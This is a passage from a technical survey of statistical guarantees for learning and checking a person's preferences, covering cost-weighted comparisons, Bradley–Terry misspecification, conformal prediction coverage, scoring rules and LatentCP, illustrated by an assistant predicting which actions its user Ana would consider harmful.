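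Mutreja and Shafer nearly match this limit for rules made of d intervals, such as "Ana expects harm if the file's age falls in one of these d ranges". The company divides the pool into about d/ε equally common age groups and reports how often Ana says yes in each. The assistant tests the summary's accuracy on its own sample, then computes the best set of intervals from the summary. The assistant needs √d · ln(1/δ)/ε^2.5 samples, up to a constant factor. Goldwasser and colleagues had earlier found that, for certain other classes, checking takes nearly as many samples as learning if the checker must accept a rule from the class itself.

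If the class contains a perfect rule, the gap has no limit, as Goldwasser and colleagues pointed out. A near-optimal rule then makes almost no errors, and 300 answers without an error are enough to certify an error rate of at most 1%, however large the class is. So misspecification is the reason near-optimality takes many answers to check. Ana may not need to check it, since she can decide whether an error rate is acceptable without knowing whether another rule would have done better.

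### When some mistakes cost more than others

The bounds so far count all mistakes equally, which is harmless if some rule is always right. When every rule is wrong somewhere, choosing a rule means choosing which mistakes to make, and the rule that makes the fewest may be the most harmful.

Bhatia and colleagues analyse this problem. They write u*(x, y) for the value, between 0 and 1, of making decision y in case x. The learner doesn't know u*, which can vary in any way from case to case. The learner's excess risk is the average value of the best rule in the class minus that of the rule the learner chose.

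Their example has three equally common clusters of cases and two rules that each get one cluster wrong. For Ana, the clusters could be recent drafts, medium-aged duplicates, and old tax records. She expects harm from deleting drafts and tax records but not from deleting duplicates. Rule f₁ predicts harm if the file is recent, and rule f₂ predicts harm if it is old. So f₁ is wrong about tax records, f₂ is wrong about drafts, and each has an error rate of one third.

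Suppose the harm to Ana is 0.1 when she loses a draft and 0.9 when she loses a tax record. Then f₁ causes an average harm of 0.30 per action and f₂ only 0.03, so f₁ has an excess risk of 0.27. But her yes-or-no answers would be the same if the two harms were swapped, and then f₁ would be the better rule. Even with unlimited answers, the assistant can't guarantee a lower expected excess risk than the 0.13 it would get by tossing a coin to choose a rule. Bhatia and colleagues call this a constant excess risk because more data does not reduce it.

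Asking a person which of two decisions is better in a single case doesn't solve the problem either. With only two options, a question such as "Is it better to keep this tax record or delete it?" just repeats the yes-or-no question. With more than two, comparisons reveal something about how bad different mistakes are. For example, they can show that mistaking a stop sign for a postbox is worse than mistaking it for a red light. But they can't show whether it matters more to recognise stop signs or postboxes.

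Bhatia and colleagues therefore propose k-comparisons. The learner picks k cases and two lists of decisions for them, y₁, …, y_k and y₁′, …, y_k′, and asks which total is larger:

Σ u*(x_i, y_i) or Σ u*(x_i, y_i′), summed over i = 1, …, k.

An ordinary comparison has k = 1. In the example, a 2-comparison is enough to decide which function to use. The assistant asks Ana, "Would you rather I deleted this draft and kept this tax record, or the other way round?" She would rather lose the draft, so the assistant should use f₂.

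For yes-or-no decisions, they prove that a learner with k-comparisons can achieve

excess risk ≤ 2T + (2u_max/k) · (share of sampled cases that the best rule on the sample gets wrong).

T is the uniform convergence margin for average value, the counterpart of t, and it shrinks as the sample grows. u_max is the loss from the worst mistake in the sample. The last factor is zero if some rule in the class makes the right decision in every sampled case, so not knowing the losses matters only when the class is misspecified. With no restriction on u*, the learner could never learn the loss from every possible mistake, but surprisingly, it only has to estimate losses for the sampled cases.

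### What k-comparisons ask of the person

The learner estimates how bad each mistake is with an algorithm called Comptron, which uses binary search. The learner first gets Ana's yes-or-no answer about each sampled action and uses 2-comparisons to find the worst mistake in the sample. It then compares every other mistake with that one. If the worst mistake is emptying a savings account and k = 16, the learner might begin by asking, "Would eight mistakes like this be worse than four emptied savings accounts?" Ana's answer shows whether the mistake is at least half as bad as emptying the account. If it is, the learner next compares eight of these mistakes with six emptied accounts, and if not, with two.

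Three rounds of this search put each cost within one eighth of the largest cost. If the best rule is wrong on 10% of the sample, the second term of the bound is at most 0.0125. But for 1,000 sampled actions, Ana has to answer about 5,000 questions, because each action needs two to get started and three for the search. This would take her 10 to 14 hours if she answered as quickly as people answered the kidney questions, and she would probably be slower.

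The answers may also be unreliable. For noisy answers, Bhatia and colleagues have a version of the algorithm that repeats each question and takes the majority answer. If Ana answers the search questions wrongly 15% of the time, each one must be repeated about 180 times, based on the constants in their proof. The proof assumes the repetitions are independent, but a person would remember her earlier answers. The method also assumes that harms add up, so that eight lost drafts are exactly eight times as bad as one, which Ana may not accept. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that larger comparisons are harder and could make answers noisier or more biased, but they leave this problem to future work.

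No other method can improve on the 1/k rate in general. With k = 10, the closest uneven comparison between two kinds of mistake sets four of one against five of the other, so Ana's answers would be the same whether the second kind were 85% or 95% as bad as the first. Bhatia and colleagues construct a problem in which the best rule depends on a difference too small to detect, so every learner has an excess risk of at least some constant divided by k. Many real problems are easier, and they describe an estimator that takes advantage of this, but it needs on the order of n^k questions for n sampled cases. With unlimited k, the learner could find the best rule, but only by having the person compare entire rules across every case.

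### Can ordinary choices reveal costs?

Choices made under uncertainty can reveal how someone weighs two kinds of mistake. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives the example of a doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating a patient who isn't having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat a patient who is. A doctor who minimises expected loss treats a patient when the probability of a heart attack is at least c. An observer who knows these probabilities can estimate c from the probability at which the doctor starts treating.

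They prove that the estimate is within ε of c, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

n = ln(2/δ) / (p_c · ε)

decisions, where p_c measures how common borderline cases are. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p_c = 1, and 74 decisions determine c to within 0.05 at 95% confidence. If every case is clear-cut, no number of decisions is enough, because doctors with very different priorities would all act the same way. When borderline cases are rare, an observer can predict nearly all of a doctor's decisions and still have a poor estimate of c.

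Laidlaw and Russell also allow for doctors who don't use the best possible rule. A doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate, then choose the best rule based on those. If the observer knows which information the doctor uses, the formula stays the same, with the probabilities recalculated from that information. If the observer has to infer which information the doctor uses, the required number of decisions grows with 1/ε², and the proof needs an extra smoothness condition on the possible rules. But if the observer assumes only that the doctor's rule is nearly optimal, even infinitely many decisions may not identify c.

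This is consistent with the three-cluster example because Laidlaw and Russell assume that the same c applies to every patient and that the observer knows the true probabilities, while Bhatia and colleagues let the loss from a mistake vary freely between cases. An assistant could estimate how Ana weighs needless caution against lost files, but only by assuming that she weighs them the same way for drafts and tax records.

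### Predicting comparisons and recovering values

Researchers often learn preferences from comparisons between two options, including when they train language models on human feedback. The simplest model of the person is a linear utility function, which gives each option a score w · x, where x lists the option's m features and w contains the person's weights. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) ask what a learner can learn from randomly drawn pairs if this model is correct.

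If the person's answers contain no noise, on the order of (m + ln(1/δ))/ε comparisons are enough to predict them with an error rate of ε, whatever the distribution of pairs. But it can be impossible to recover the weights from the same data. For example, if one option in every pair is better on all m features, any non-negative weights give the same answers, so the learner predicts perfectly but learns nothing about w.

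Ge and colleagues want the learner to predict which option the person really prefers, and mistaken answers make this harder. In standard noise models, people make more mistakes as the options get closer in value, and their answers about nearly tied options are almost random. If the pool consists of such pairs, the number of comparisons needed can grow exponentially with 1/ε. The agnostic bound still applies to predicting the person's next answer, because near a tie even the best rule is wrong about half the time and an ordinary rule is hardly worse. Ge and colleagues prove that the difficulty of finding the true preference goes away for "well-behaved" distributions, which spread the pairs out enough that few are close to a tie.

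Noise can also help if the learner knows its exact form. If Ana picks the better option 60% of the time in one pair and 95% in another, the difference shows how strongly she prefers it. The Bradley–Terry model, the most common model of comparisons, turns this idea into a formula. It gives each option y a score r(y) and sets

Pr[y preferred to y′] = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′)))).

Ge and colleagues note that, under this model, a learner can recover linear weights from random pairs if the pairs vary enough in every direction. They also show that a learner who can choose its questions doesn't need the noise, because it can find w to within ε by binary search, using on the order of m · ln(√m/ε) comparisons. With ten features and ε = 0.01, this is about eight questions for each of nine weights, if every question halves the remaining range exactly. But these results assume that the utility function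 is linear. If it isn't, the search still returns weights, and measuring how badly they fit would require a separate random sample.

### When the Bradley–Terry model is false

In the Bradley–Terry model, the probabilities for some pairs determine those for others. If Ana prefers A to B with odds of 2 to 1, and B to C with odds of 2 to 1, then under the model she must prefer A to C with odds of 4 to 1. A real person's preferences might not follow this rule. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that, in that case, fitting the model to enough data gives the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the true ones. "Closest" means the lowest average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

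The weighting of the questions can greatly change the model's predictions. Suppose Ana prefers A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 70% of the time. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives the options equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. If the data contain only A against B and B against C, the model fits both pairs perfectly but predicts that she prefers A to C 84% of the time, when the true figure is 30%.

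Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on simulated preferences among 16 items. When the Bradley–Terry model was true, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 percentage points with 128 comparisons to 2.8 with 131,072. When they altered the preferences so that no Bradley–Terry model could fit them, the error fell only from 10.2 points to 6.6. The learned scores still approached the ones the theory predicts, so the remaining error came mostly from the model rather than a lack of data.

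They also show that a Bradley–Terry model can always represent the preferences in a dataset if the process that produces the data draws the preferred and rejected options independently of each other. Datasets often break this condition, for example when someone writes the preferred response by editing the rejected one. This is a reason to check the model, though it doesn't prove the model false.

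### When training minimises a different loss

The agnostic guarantee applies to the rule with the fewest wrong answers. Finding that rule often takes too much computation, so most training methods minimise a smoother quantity. For comparisons, that quantity is usually the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the preferred option's score minus the other option's score. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for training language models on human preferences, uses a version of this loss.

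Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, prove that a nearly minimal logistic loss doesn't guarantee a nearly minimal number of wrong answers. Their proof uses a single pair of options so similar that every rule in the class gives them almost the same score. Suppose the scores can differ by at most 0.01. The best rule then has a loss of 0.688. A rule that puts the options in the wrong order is wrong every time, but its loss is at most 0.698, which is within 0.01 of the best. Mohri and Zhong argue that neural networks naturally allow such pairs, because the networks give similar scores to similar responses.

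Their remedy is to penalise a rule during training unless it scores the preferred option higher by at least a given margin. A fixed margin would require clearly different scores even for near-synonyms, so they make the margin depend on how different the responses are. In their experiments, text generated with this method won 58.5% of head-to-head comparisons.

The theorem compares a rule's loss with the lowest loss in its class, but a low absolute loss is also informative. Each pair the rule puts in the wrong order adds at least ln 2 (about 0.69) to the total loss, so an average loss of 0.07 on a set of comparisons means the rule gets at most about 10% of them wrong. A held-out test also remains valid whatever loss the assistant minimised in training.

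## What does conformal prediction guarantee about a person's next answer?

A certified error rate describes the predictor as a whole, but before deleting a particular file, Ana's assistant also has to decide whether to rely on the predictor or ask her. Conformal prediction helps with this decision because it outputs a larger set of answers when the predictor is unsure. Vovk and colleagues introduced the method in 1999. Split conformal prediction, a simpler version from 2002, is the most widely used today.

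### From 99 answers to a prediction set

The assistant can build its predictor in any way and from any data. Suppose the predictor gives each question a probability that Ana will say yes. The assistant then draws 99 new questions at random from the pool and asks her, which takes 12 to 16 minutes at the pace of the kidney studies. These are the calibration questions. For 90% coverage, the recipe given by Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, continues as follows:

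1. Score each of Ana's 99 answers as 1 minus the probability that the predictor gave to that answer. If the predictor put "yes" at 0.8, a yes from Ana scores 0.2 and a no scores 0.8, so high scores mark surprises.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new question, score both possible answers and output every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.7, the set includes every answer with a predicted probability of at least 0.3. If an action has a 95% predicted chance of a yes, its set is {yes}. If the chance is 60%, the set contains both answers, and the assistant should ask Ana.

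The guarantee follows from counting ranks. If Ana also answered the new question, the score of her answer would join the other 99. The questions are exchangeable and the predictor was fixed before the assistant drew them, so if there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (lowest) to 100. Her answer is in the set exactly when fewer than 90 of the calibration scores are lower than the new one. This is the same as the new score having a rank of at most 90, which has probability 90/100.

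For n calibration questions and coverage 1 − α, the threshold is the score with rank

⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The coverage is at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With fewer than nine calibration questions, the rank for 90% coverage is larger than n, so the assistant has to output both answers every time.

Tied scores can only raise the coverage, but they can make the sets crude. If a predictor gives only yes or no, without a probability, every score is 0 or 1 and the method amounts to a pass-or-fail test of the predictor. If the predictor misses at most 9 of the 99 questions, the threshold is 0 and the assistant always outputs the predictor's guess. If it misses 10 or more, the threshold is 1 and the assistant always outputs both answers.

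The same method works for other kinds of answer. If Ana rates the expected harm from 0 to 100, the score can be the distance between her rating and the predicted one. If the 90th-smallest distance is 12, the interval for every new action is the prediction plus or minus 12.

### What happens when the predictor is bad

A bad predictor keeps its coverage because it gives high scores to Ana's actual answers, which raises the threshold and lets more answers into the sets. To put numbers on this, take an idealised family of predictors in which the chance of giving Ana's actual answer a probability below x is x^k. With k = 1, the predictor's probabilities are random numbers unrelated to Ana, and a larger k means a better predictor. If the threshold gives exactly 90% coverage, the results are:

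| k | Error rate of the predictor's best guess | Threshold | One answer | Both | Neither | Wrong when it gives one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.90 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.68 | 63% | 37% | 0% | 16% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.54 | 95% | 5% | 0% | 11% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.37 | 91% | 0% | 9% | 0.8% |

The random predictor reaches 90% coverage by outputting both answers 80% of the time, which is always correct, and one answer at random the rest of the time. The best predictor's guess is right 97% of the time, above the 90% target, and its low threshold excludes both answers whenever it is undecided. An empty set is always wrong, so the assistant should treat it as another reason to ask Ana.

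The last column matters most if the assistant acts without asking whenever the set has one answer. The guarantee limits wrong single answers to 10% of all questions, but they can be a much larger share of the questions on which the assistant acts. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* explains this in terms of betting. Before anyone sees the data, 9-to-1 odds on a 90% set are safe. Afterwards, a set that contains both answers is certain to be right and an empty set is certain to be wrong, so betting odds can no longer be based on the 90%. An assistant that acts only on single answers should therefore also run a held-out test on the questions that produce them.

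### Coverage for the sample in hand

The 90% is also an average over calibration samples. Once Ana has answered her 99 questions, the threshold and the share of the pool it covers are fixed. We don't know this share, but we know its distribution over random samples. If we replace each score with the fraction of the pool that has a lower score, and there are no ties, the 99 calibration scores become independent random numbers distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The coverage is the 90th smallest of them, so it has a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

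About 46% of samples give Ana less than 90% coverage, though usually only slightly less. Nine in ten give between 84.7% and 94.4%. Raising the number of calibration questions to 999 cuts the standard deviation of the coverage to just under 1 point, but Ana would have to answer questions for two to three hours.

Alternatively, the assistant can pick a stricter threshold and get a PAC-style guarantee: with probability at least 95% over the calibration sample, the coverage is at least 90%. If it uses the j-th smallest of the 99 scores, the coverage falls below 90% only if at least j of them come from the lowest-scoring 90% of the pool. The probability of this is

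Σ C(99, i) · 0.9^i · 0.1^(99 − i), summed over i = j, …, 99.

It is 6.1% for j = 94 and 2.5% for j = 95, so the assistant should use the 95th smallest score. For the k = 2 predictor in the table, this raises the share of questions whose prediction set contains both answers from 37% to about 55%.

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) proves this guarantee and notes that it is nearly the same as Langford's bound for a held-out test. Conformal prediction starts with a limit on the error rate, calculates how many mistakes that limit allows (here 4 in 99), and moves the threshold until the sets make that many, whereas Langford's bound calculates the limit from the number of mistakes. Vovk also gives a simpler version based on Hoeffding's inequality, but it needs at least 150 calibration questions for these targets. The exact version needs only 29, with the largest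 score as the threshold.

This stronger guarantee requires independent draws, as Angelopoulos and colleagues stress, whereas the guarantee about average coverage requires only exchangeability. Suppose Ana's pool had 100 questions and the assistant asked 99 of them without repeats. The set would either contain her answer to the remaining question or not, so the coverage given that sample would be 100% or 0%, even though it averages 90% over all the ways to leave one question out. With 99 draws from a pool of 10,000, the difference between sampling without repeats and sampling independently is negligible.

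When Ana's answers are split between building the predictor and calibrating it, each answer is used for only one purpose. Full conformal prediction uses all of them for both. For each new question, it retrains the predictor twice, once as if Ana had said yes and once as if she had said no, and keeps every answer that doesn't look unusual next to her real ones. The average guarantee still holds, but the PAC-style guarantee can fail badly. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an artificial scoring rule for which, when the sample is large, nearly 10% of samples give zero coverage. They say that scoring rules used in practice may well behave better.

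The average guarantee holds only if the coverage level is chosen before looking at the calibration answers. In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) designed a system that gives a human expert a set of labels and requires the expert to pick one of them. They wanted to use the calibration data to choose the coverage level at which experts would do best. Since n calibration examples allow only n different thresholds, they estimated the experts' success rate at each one and used the union bound to correct for having tried them all.

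### Coverage that misses the important answers

Coverage averaged over the whole pool is called marginal coverage, and it allows errors to be concentrated in any part of the pool. Suppose Ana expects harm from 10% of the actions in the pool. An assistant that outputs {no} for every action has 90% coverage but never warns her about any action she expects to be harmful. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are 95% reliable across all patients but always wrong for those under 25.

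Vovk measured a milder case on a standard collection of 4,601 spam and genuine emails. He calibrated on 999 messages with a target error rate of 5%, tested on 1,000 others, and repeated this for eight random splits of the data. The average error rate was 5.75%, but it was 3.6% for genuine email and 9.1% for spam.

Ana would presumably prefer conditional coverage, which means at least 90% coverage for each question. Without assumptions about her, any method that guarantees this gives nearly useless prediction sets.

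Suppose the assistant has 300 of Ana's answers, from independent draws, to build and calibrate the predictor. Suppose also that a second woman, Bea, would answer every question as Ana does except one, such as the question about closing an old bank account. If a method has 90% coverage on every question for every person, it must include Ana's answer to this question at least 90% of the time when it serves Ana, and Bea's at least 90% of the time when it serves Bea. But 300 draws from a pool of 10,000 include this question only 3% of the time, and otherwise the method gets the same data from both women. So when it serves Ana, it must also include Bea's answer at least 87% of the time. It must therefore output both answers at least 77% of the time, and the same is true for every other question in the pool.

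In an infinite pool where no single question has a positive probability, the sample almost never includes the chosen question, and the 87% rises to 90%. More generally, Vovk proves that for any finite list of possible answers, each answer must be in the set with probability at least 1 − α. A method that ignores Ana, and outputs both answers 90% of the time and neither 10% of the time, does just as well. For numerical answers, *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) had already shown that the prediction intervals must be infinitely long. The theorems apply to every such pool, however simple Ana's beliefs are, because the method has to allow for someone like Bea.

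Assumptions about Ana would remove the problem. Lei and Wasserman show that if similar cases have similar distributions of answers, a suitable conformal method approaches conditional coverage as the sample grows. But the guarantee then depends on that assumption holding for Ana, so it is no longer prior-free.

A finite pool can also help if Ana answers some questions more than once. If her answers waver, the assistant may want to know how likely she is to say yes to a given question. That is harder than predicting her next answer, because the assistant never observes the probability itself. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, study intervals that contain this probability for a randomly chosen question, with a set confidence. If the pool has far more than n² questions, n random draws almost never repeat one, and the intervals can't become narrow even for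 very large n. The intervals can become narrow when the pool has far fewer than n² questions, and the shortest possible width then shrinks in proportion to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2) for a pool of M equally likely questions. For Ana's 10,000 questions, this change happens at around 100 answers. The intervals can shrink even when the sample contains only a small part of the pool, because the assistant can use the repeated questions to measure how well a predictor estimates her probabilities on average across the whole pool, including the unasked questions.

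### Guarantees for groups of questions

A guarantee for groups of questions falls between one for the whole pool and one for a single question. Barber and colleagues first consider the most ambitious version, at least 1 − α coverage for every group that makes up at least a share δ of the pool, including groups nobody has thought of. Raising the overall coverage is an easy way to achieve this. With 99% coverage overall, the misses are at most 1% of the pool, so even if they all fall in one group that makes up 10% of the pool, that group still has 90% coverage. In general, this method requires overall coverage of 1 − αδ.

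At 99% coverage, Ana's threshold is the largest of her 99 scores. The k = 2 predictor would then output both answers 80% of the time, up from 37%. Barber and colleagues prove that, for numerical answers when no question has positive probability, no method can guarantee coverage for every large group of questions with prediction sets meaningfully smaller than those from raising coverage on all questions.

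Covering a few groups chosen beforehand takes far fewer questions. The assistant can sort actions into groups such as money, files, messages, calendar and settings, and calibrate each separately so that each has its own 90% coverage. If a tenth of the pool involves money, 99 random questions include only about ten on money, which is barely enough to set a threshold, so the assistant should draw 99 from each group. For five groups, this would take Ana 62 to 81 minutes. Vovk advises against groups with fewer than about 100 examples.

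Groups can also depend on the answer, which solves the problem of the assistant that always outputs {no}. The assistant computes a threshold for "yes" from the calibration questions Ana answered yes, and a separate one for "no" from the rest. Among the actions she expects to cause harm, at least 90% will then have "yes" in the set. In Vovk's spam experiment, this method brought the error rates to 5.1% for genuine email and 5.2% for spam. Ana could also require 99% coverage for harmful actions and accept 80% for harmless ones. But 99% coverage for harmful actions requires at least 99 yeses, and the assistant can't know in advance which questions will get one. If she says yes to a tenth of them, it would have to ask about 990 questions.

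A different rule is needed when groups overlap, as when an action involves money, can't be undone and affects another person. Barber and colleagues calculate a threshold for each group and give every action the largest threshold among its groups. They prove that this achieves the target coverage in each group in the chosen family that makes up at least a share δ of the pool. The prediction sets stay reasonably small only if the family is simple, meaning that its VC dimension is well below δn/ln²(n), up to a constant factor, where n is the number of calibration questions. With 1,000 questions and groups that make up at least 10% of the pool, that expression is only about 2. If the VC dimension is above roughly 2n, the method is again no better than raising the coverage for everything.

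A guarantee for a group also protects Ana against one kind of distribution shift. If she starts using the assistant only for her finances, the coverage guarantee for questions about money still holds, as long as those questions come up in the same proportions relative to each other as before. The choice of groups therefore determines which shifts within the pool the guarantee holds under. Weighted versions of conformal prediction extend the guarantee to shifts that change how often each question comes up.

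### Ana's answers or everyone's?

So far, all the calibration answers have come from Ana. A company with many users could calibrate on other people's answers instead, without asking her anything. It picks 99 users at random, asks each of them one random question, and computes the threshold as before. The rank argument then gives 90% coverage for a random question to a new, randomly chosen user.

This average is over people as well as questions. Coverage of 96% for nine tenths of users and 36% for the rest averages to 90%, so the certificate is valid even though the sets miss most of the minority's answers. In the extreme case, the sets could miss every answer from a tenth of users. Ana can't tell from the certificate whether she is in that tenth, and she may well be if she expects harm from things that most people consider routine.

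Collecting more answers per person doesn't solve this, and it can even invalidate the average guarantee. If the company pools 100 answers from each of 50 users, the 5,000 scores come in 50 blocks, one per user. A new user's score belongs to none of these blocks, so it isn't exchangeable with the others and the rank argument fails. If the 50 users were unusually predictable, the threshold would be too low for everyone else, no matter how many questions those 50 answered.

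The company also can't guarantee useful coverage for each individual without asking that individual questions. A woman could match Ana in everything the company knows but give the opposite answer to every question. Without answers from either, the company has to produce the same sets for both. To cover each woman 90% of the time, it must include both answers at least 80% of the time. Calibrating separately by age or profession narrows the average to people who share that trait with Ana, but this woman would be in the same group.

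Other people's answers are still useful for building the predictor, since that step can use any data. The assistant can train on thousands of users and then calibrate on 99 answers from Ana. If she thinks like most users, her scores will be low and her prediction sets will mostly contain a single answer. If she doesn't, her threshold will rise and the assistant will ask her more often, but she will have the same coverage guarantee as anyone else.

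## When do a person's answers show what the person believes?

A held-out test counts the answers a predictor gets wrong, and a conformal set covers Ana's next answer. Neither measures what she believes. To infer a belief from an answer, the assistant needs an assumption about how her beliefs produce her answers.

### Different beliefs, same answers

Suppose Ana says "yes, I expect harm" whenever she thinks harm is more than 50% likely. For every action, Cara's odds of harm are a quarter of Ana's, but Cara says yes whenever she thinks harm is more than 20% likely. If Ana thinks a bank transfer is 60% likely to cause harm, Cara thinks it is 27% likely, and both say yes. When Ana is at her 50% threshold, her odds are 1 to 1 and Cara's are 1 to 4, which is Cara's 20% threshold. The two women would therefore give the same answers to all 10,000 questions, even though their beliefs differ.

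Economists often infer beliefs from bets instead, but Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, explains why bets have the same problem. Let μ be Ana's probability that an action causes harm. Let u₁(x) be the value to her of receiving x dollars if it does, and u₀(x) the value if it doesn't. A bet that pays x₁ after harm and x₀ otherwise is then worth

μ · u₁(x₁) + (1 − μ) · u₀(x₀).

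Ana's choices depend only on the products of belief and value. If we change her belief from 10% to 30%, divide u₁ by 3 and multiply u₀ by 9/7, every bet is worth the same to her as before. So an observer who knew how she would choose between any two bets still couldn't tell whether her belief is 10% or 30%.

The usual solution is to assume that money is worth the same to her whether or not the harm happens, which economists call state-independence. Tsakas notes that we can tell from her choices whether a description with this property fits her, but not whether it is the true description.

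### Paying for honest probabilities

The assistant could ask Ana for a probability and pay her in a way that makes honesty her best policy. Payment formulas that do this are called proper scoring rules. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, use the quadratic rule as their example. Ana reports a probability r. If x is 1 when the harm happens and 0 when it doesn't, she receives

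100 · [1 − (r − x)²].

If she believes the probability is q, her expected payment is

100 · [1 − q(1 − r)² − (1 − q)r²] = 100 · [1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)²].

Her report affects only the last term, which is smallest when r = q. A report that differs from q by d lowers her average payment by 100d². If she believes 75%, an honest report pays 81.25 on average. Reporting 50% always pays 75, which is 6.25 less.

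This derivation assumes that Ana cares only about her average payment. If she dislikes risk, she may prefer the certain 75, because an honest report pays only 43.75 when the harm doesn't happen. More often she will report a number between 50% and her true belief of 75%. Under exponential utility, the form of risk aversion that Liu and Saona study, a person who believes 75% reports 70% if she would sell a fifty-fifty chance of $100 for $42, and 60% if she would sell it for $19.

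If the assistant knows how risk-averse Ana is, it can adjust the payments so that honesty is again her best choice. If it doesn't, it can learn much less about her belief. Liu and Saona show that if a rule works at every level of exponential risk aversion, it can only pay one amount when the outcome she called more likely occurs and a smaller amount when it doesn't, except when she reports complete certainty. Such a rule reveals only whether she thinks the harm is more or less than 50% likely, which the assistant could have learned from a yes-or-no question. Another option is a binarized rule, in which her report sets her chance of winning a fixed prize, so her attitude to risk doesn't matter because there are only two possible payoffs.

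Binarized rules still assume that the prize is worth the same to Ana either way. Let v₁ be what the prize adds to her well-being if the harm happens, and v₀ what it adds otherwise. Under a binarized quadratic rule, her best report is

r = μv₁ / (μv₁ + (1 − μ)v₀).

Suppose a person thinks a transfer has a 20% chance of emptying her account, and the prize would be worth three times as much to her if it did. Her best report is 0.6/1.4, or 43%.

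Tsakas proposes a way to detect this kind of misreporting with one more question. In his example, a Democrat has reported a probability that the Democratic candidate will win. The researcher then offers a choice between two coin tosses. The first gives either both the prize and a donation to the campaign, or neither. The second gives exactly one of them. A person who values the prize more after a Democratic win does best by reporting too high a probability. That person will also choose the first coin toss, because the donation makes a win more likely. Choosing the second means the report was too low, and indifference means it was honest. The method gives the direction of the error but not its size, and it requires an action that everyone agrees would shift the odds.

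Scoring rules also require Ana's assistant to take an action before paying her for a forecast about that action, but the assistant should avoid actions she expects to cause harm.

### From observed preferences to hidden rewards

When a person compares two options, the researcher also sees which one the person prefers but not how much better the person thinks it is. In *Beyond Prediction*, Zheng, Zhou and Zhu (2026) extend conformal prediction to hidden quantities of this kind with a method called LatentCP. They point out that valid sets for a hidden quantity are impossible without some added structure. For this structure, LatentCP uses a known forward model of how people answer, which gives the probability of every answer for every value of the hidden quantity. Although the method assumes this model, they call it prior-free because it assumes no distribution over the hidden values.

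If two hidden values produce the same answers, LatentCP keeps both. In one of Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the responses depended only on the square of the hidden number, so they could not distinguish 2 from −2. LatentCP achieved its guaranteed coverage, while methods that relied on a single estimate often fell short.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, apply this method to the training of language models on human preferences. For comparisons between two responses, the hidden quantity is the difference in reward between them, and the forward model is Bradley–Terry. The construction has three steps:

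1. Use split conformal prediction to build a set C of likely answers ("prefers the first", "prefers the second" or both) that misses the person's actual answer with probability at most γ.
2. For every possible reward difference, use the Bradley–Terry model to calculate the probability that the answer falls in C.
3. Keep the reward differences for which this probability is at least 1 − γ/α, where α is the target miss rate for the hidden reward.

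The first step assumes only exchangeability, so it works however the person forms preferences, while the second step uses the model. With γ = 0.10 and α = 0.30, the cut-off is two thirds. If C contains only "prefers the first", the method keeps every reward difference of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, because those differences give the first response at least a two-thirds probability of being preferred. If C contains both answers or neither, the method keeps every possible difference.

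Liu and colleagues prove that the set misses the true reward difference with probability at most

min{1, α(1 + Δ/γ)}.

Δ measures how wrong the preference model is. It is the average total variation distance between the person's real answer probabilities and the ones the model derives from the person's true rewards. With two options, that distance is the gap between the real and modelled probabilities of preferring the first.

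To prove the bound, let R be the probability that the model, given the true rewards, assigns to answers outside C. If the model is correct, the average of R equals the chance that the person's answer falls outside C, which is at most γ. If the model is wrong, the average can be higher by up to Δ. The method discards the true reward difference only if R exceeds γ/α. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average m exceeds t with probability at most m/t, so the method discards the true difference with probability at most (γ + Δ)/(γ/α) = α(1 + Δ/γ).

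With γ = 0.10 and α = 0.30, the miss rate is at most 30% if the model is correct. This limit rises to 45% if the model's probabilities are off by 5 percentage points on average, and to 60% if they are off by 10. Beyond about 23 points, the theorem guarantees nothing about the rewards, although C still covers 90% of answers. Because the formula divides Δ by γ, choosing a smaller γ to cover more answers makes the guarantee about rewards more sensitive to the model's errors. With γ = 0.01, an average error of 5 points is enough to leave no guarantee about rewards.

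The preference data may not reveal Δ. Suppose Ana's rewards for two options differ by 2. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that she will choose the better option 88% of the time, but she chooses it only 73% of the time, which is what the model predicts for a difference of 1. If her choice probabilities always match the model's predictions for half the reward difference, she gives each answer with the same probability as a person who fits the model perfectly and whose rewards are half as far apart. Δ is zero for that person but not for Ana.

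To test the effect of a wrong model, Liu and colleagues had to choose the rewards themselves. They assigned rewards to six candidate responses for each of a set of real prompts and used those rewards to simulate rankings. They then disturbed the rankings by either swapping two adjacent responses 10% of the time or making later choices up to 10% noisier. With or without these disturbances, the sets contained the assigned rewards about 98% of the time, far above the 70% target. The bound can therefore be very cautious. But both disturbances were mild, so the experiment doesn't show how often the sets would contain the rewards if the model were badly wrong.

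### When an evaluator misjudges what happened

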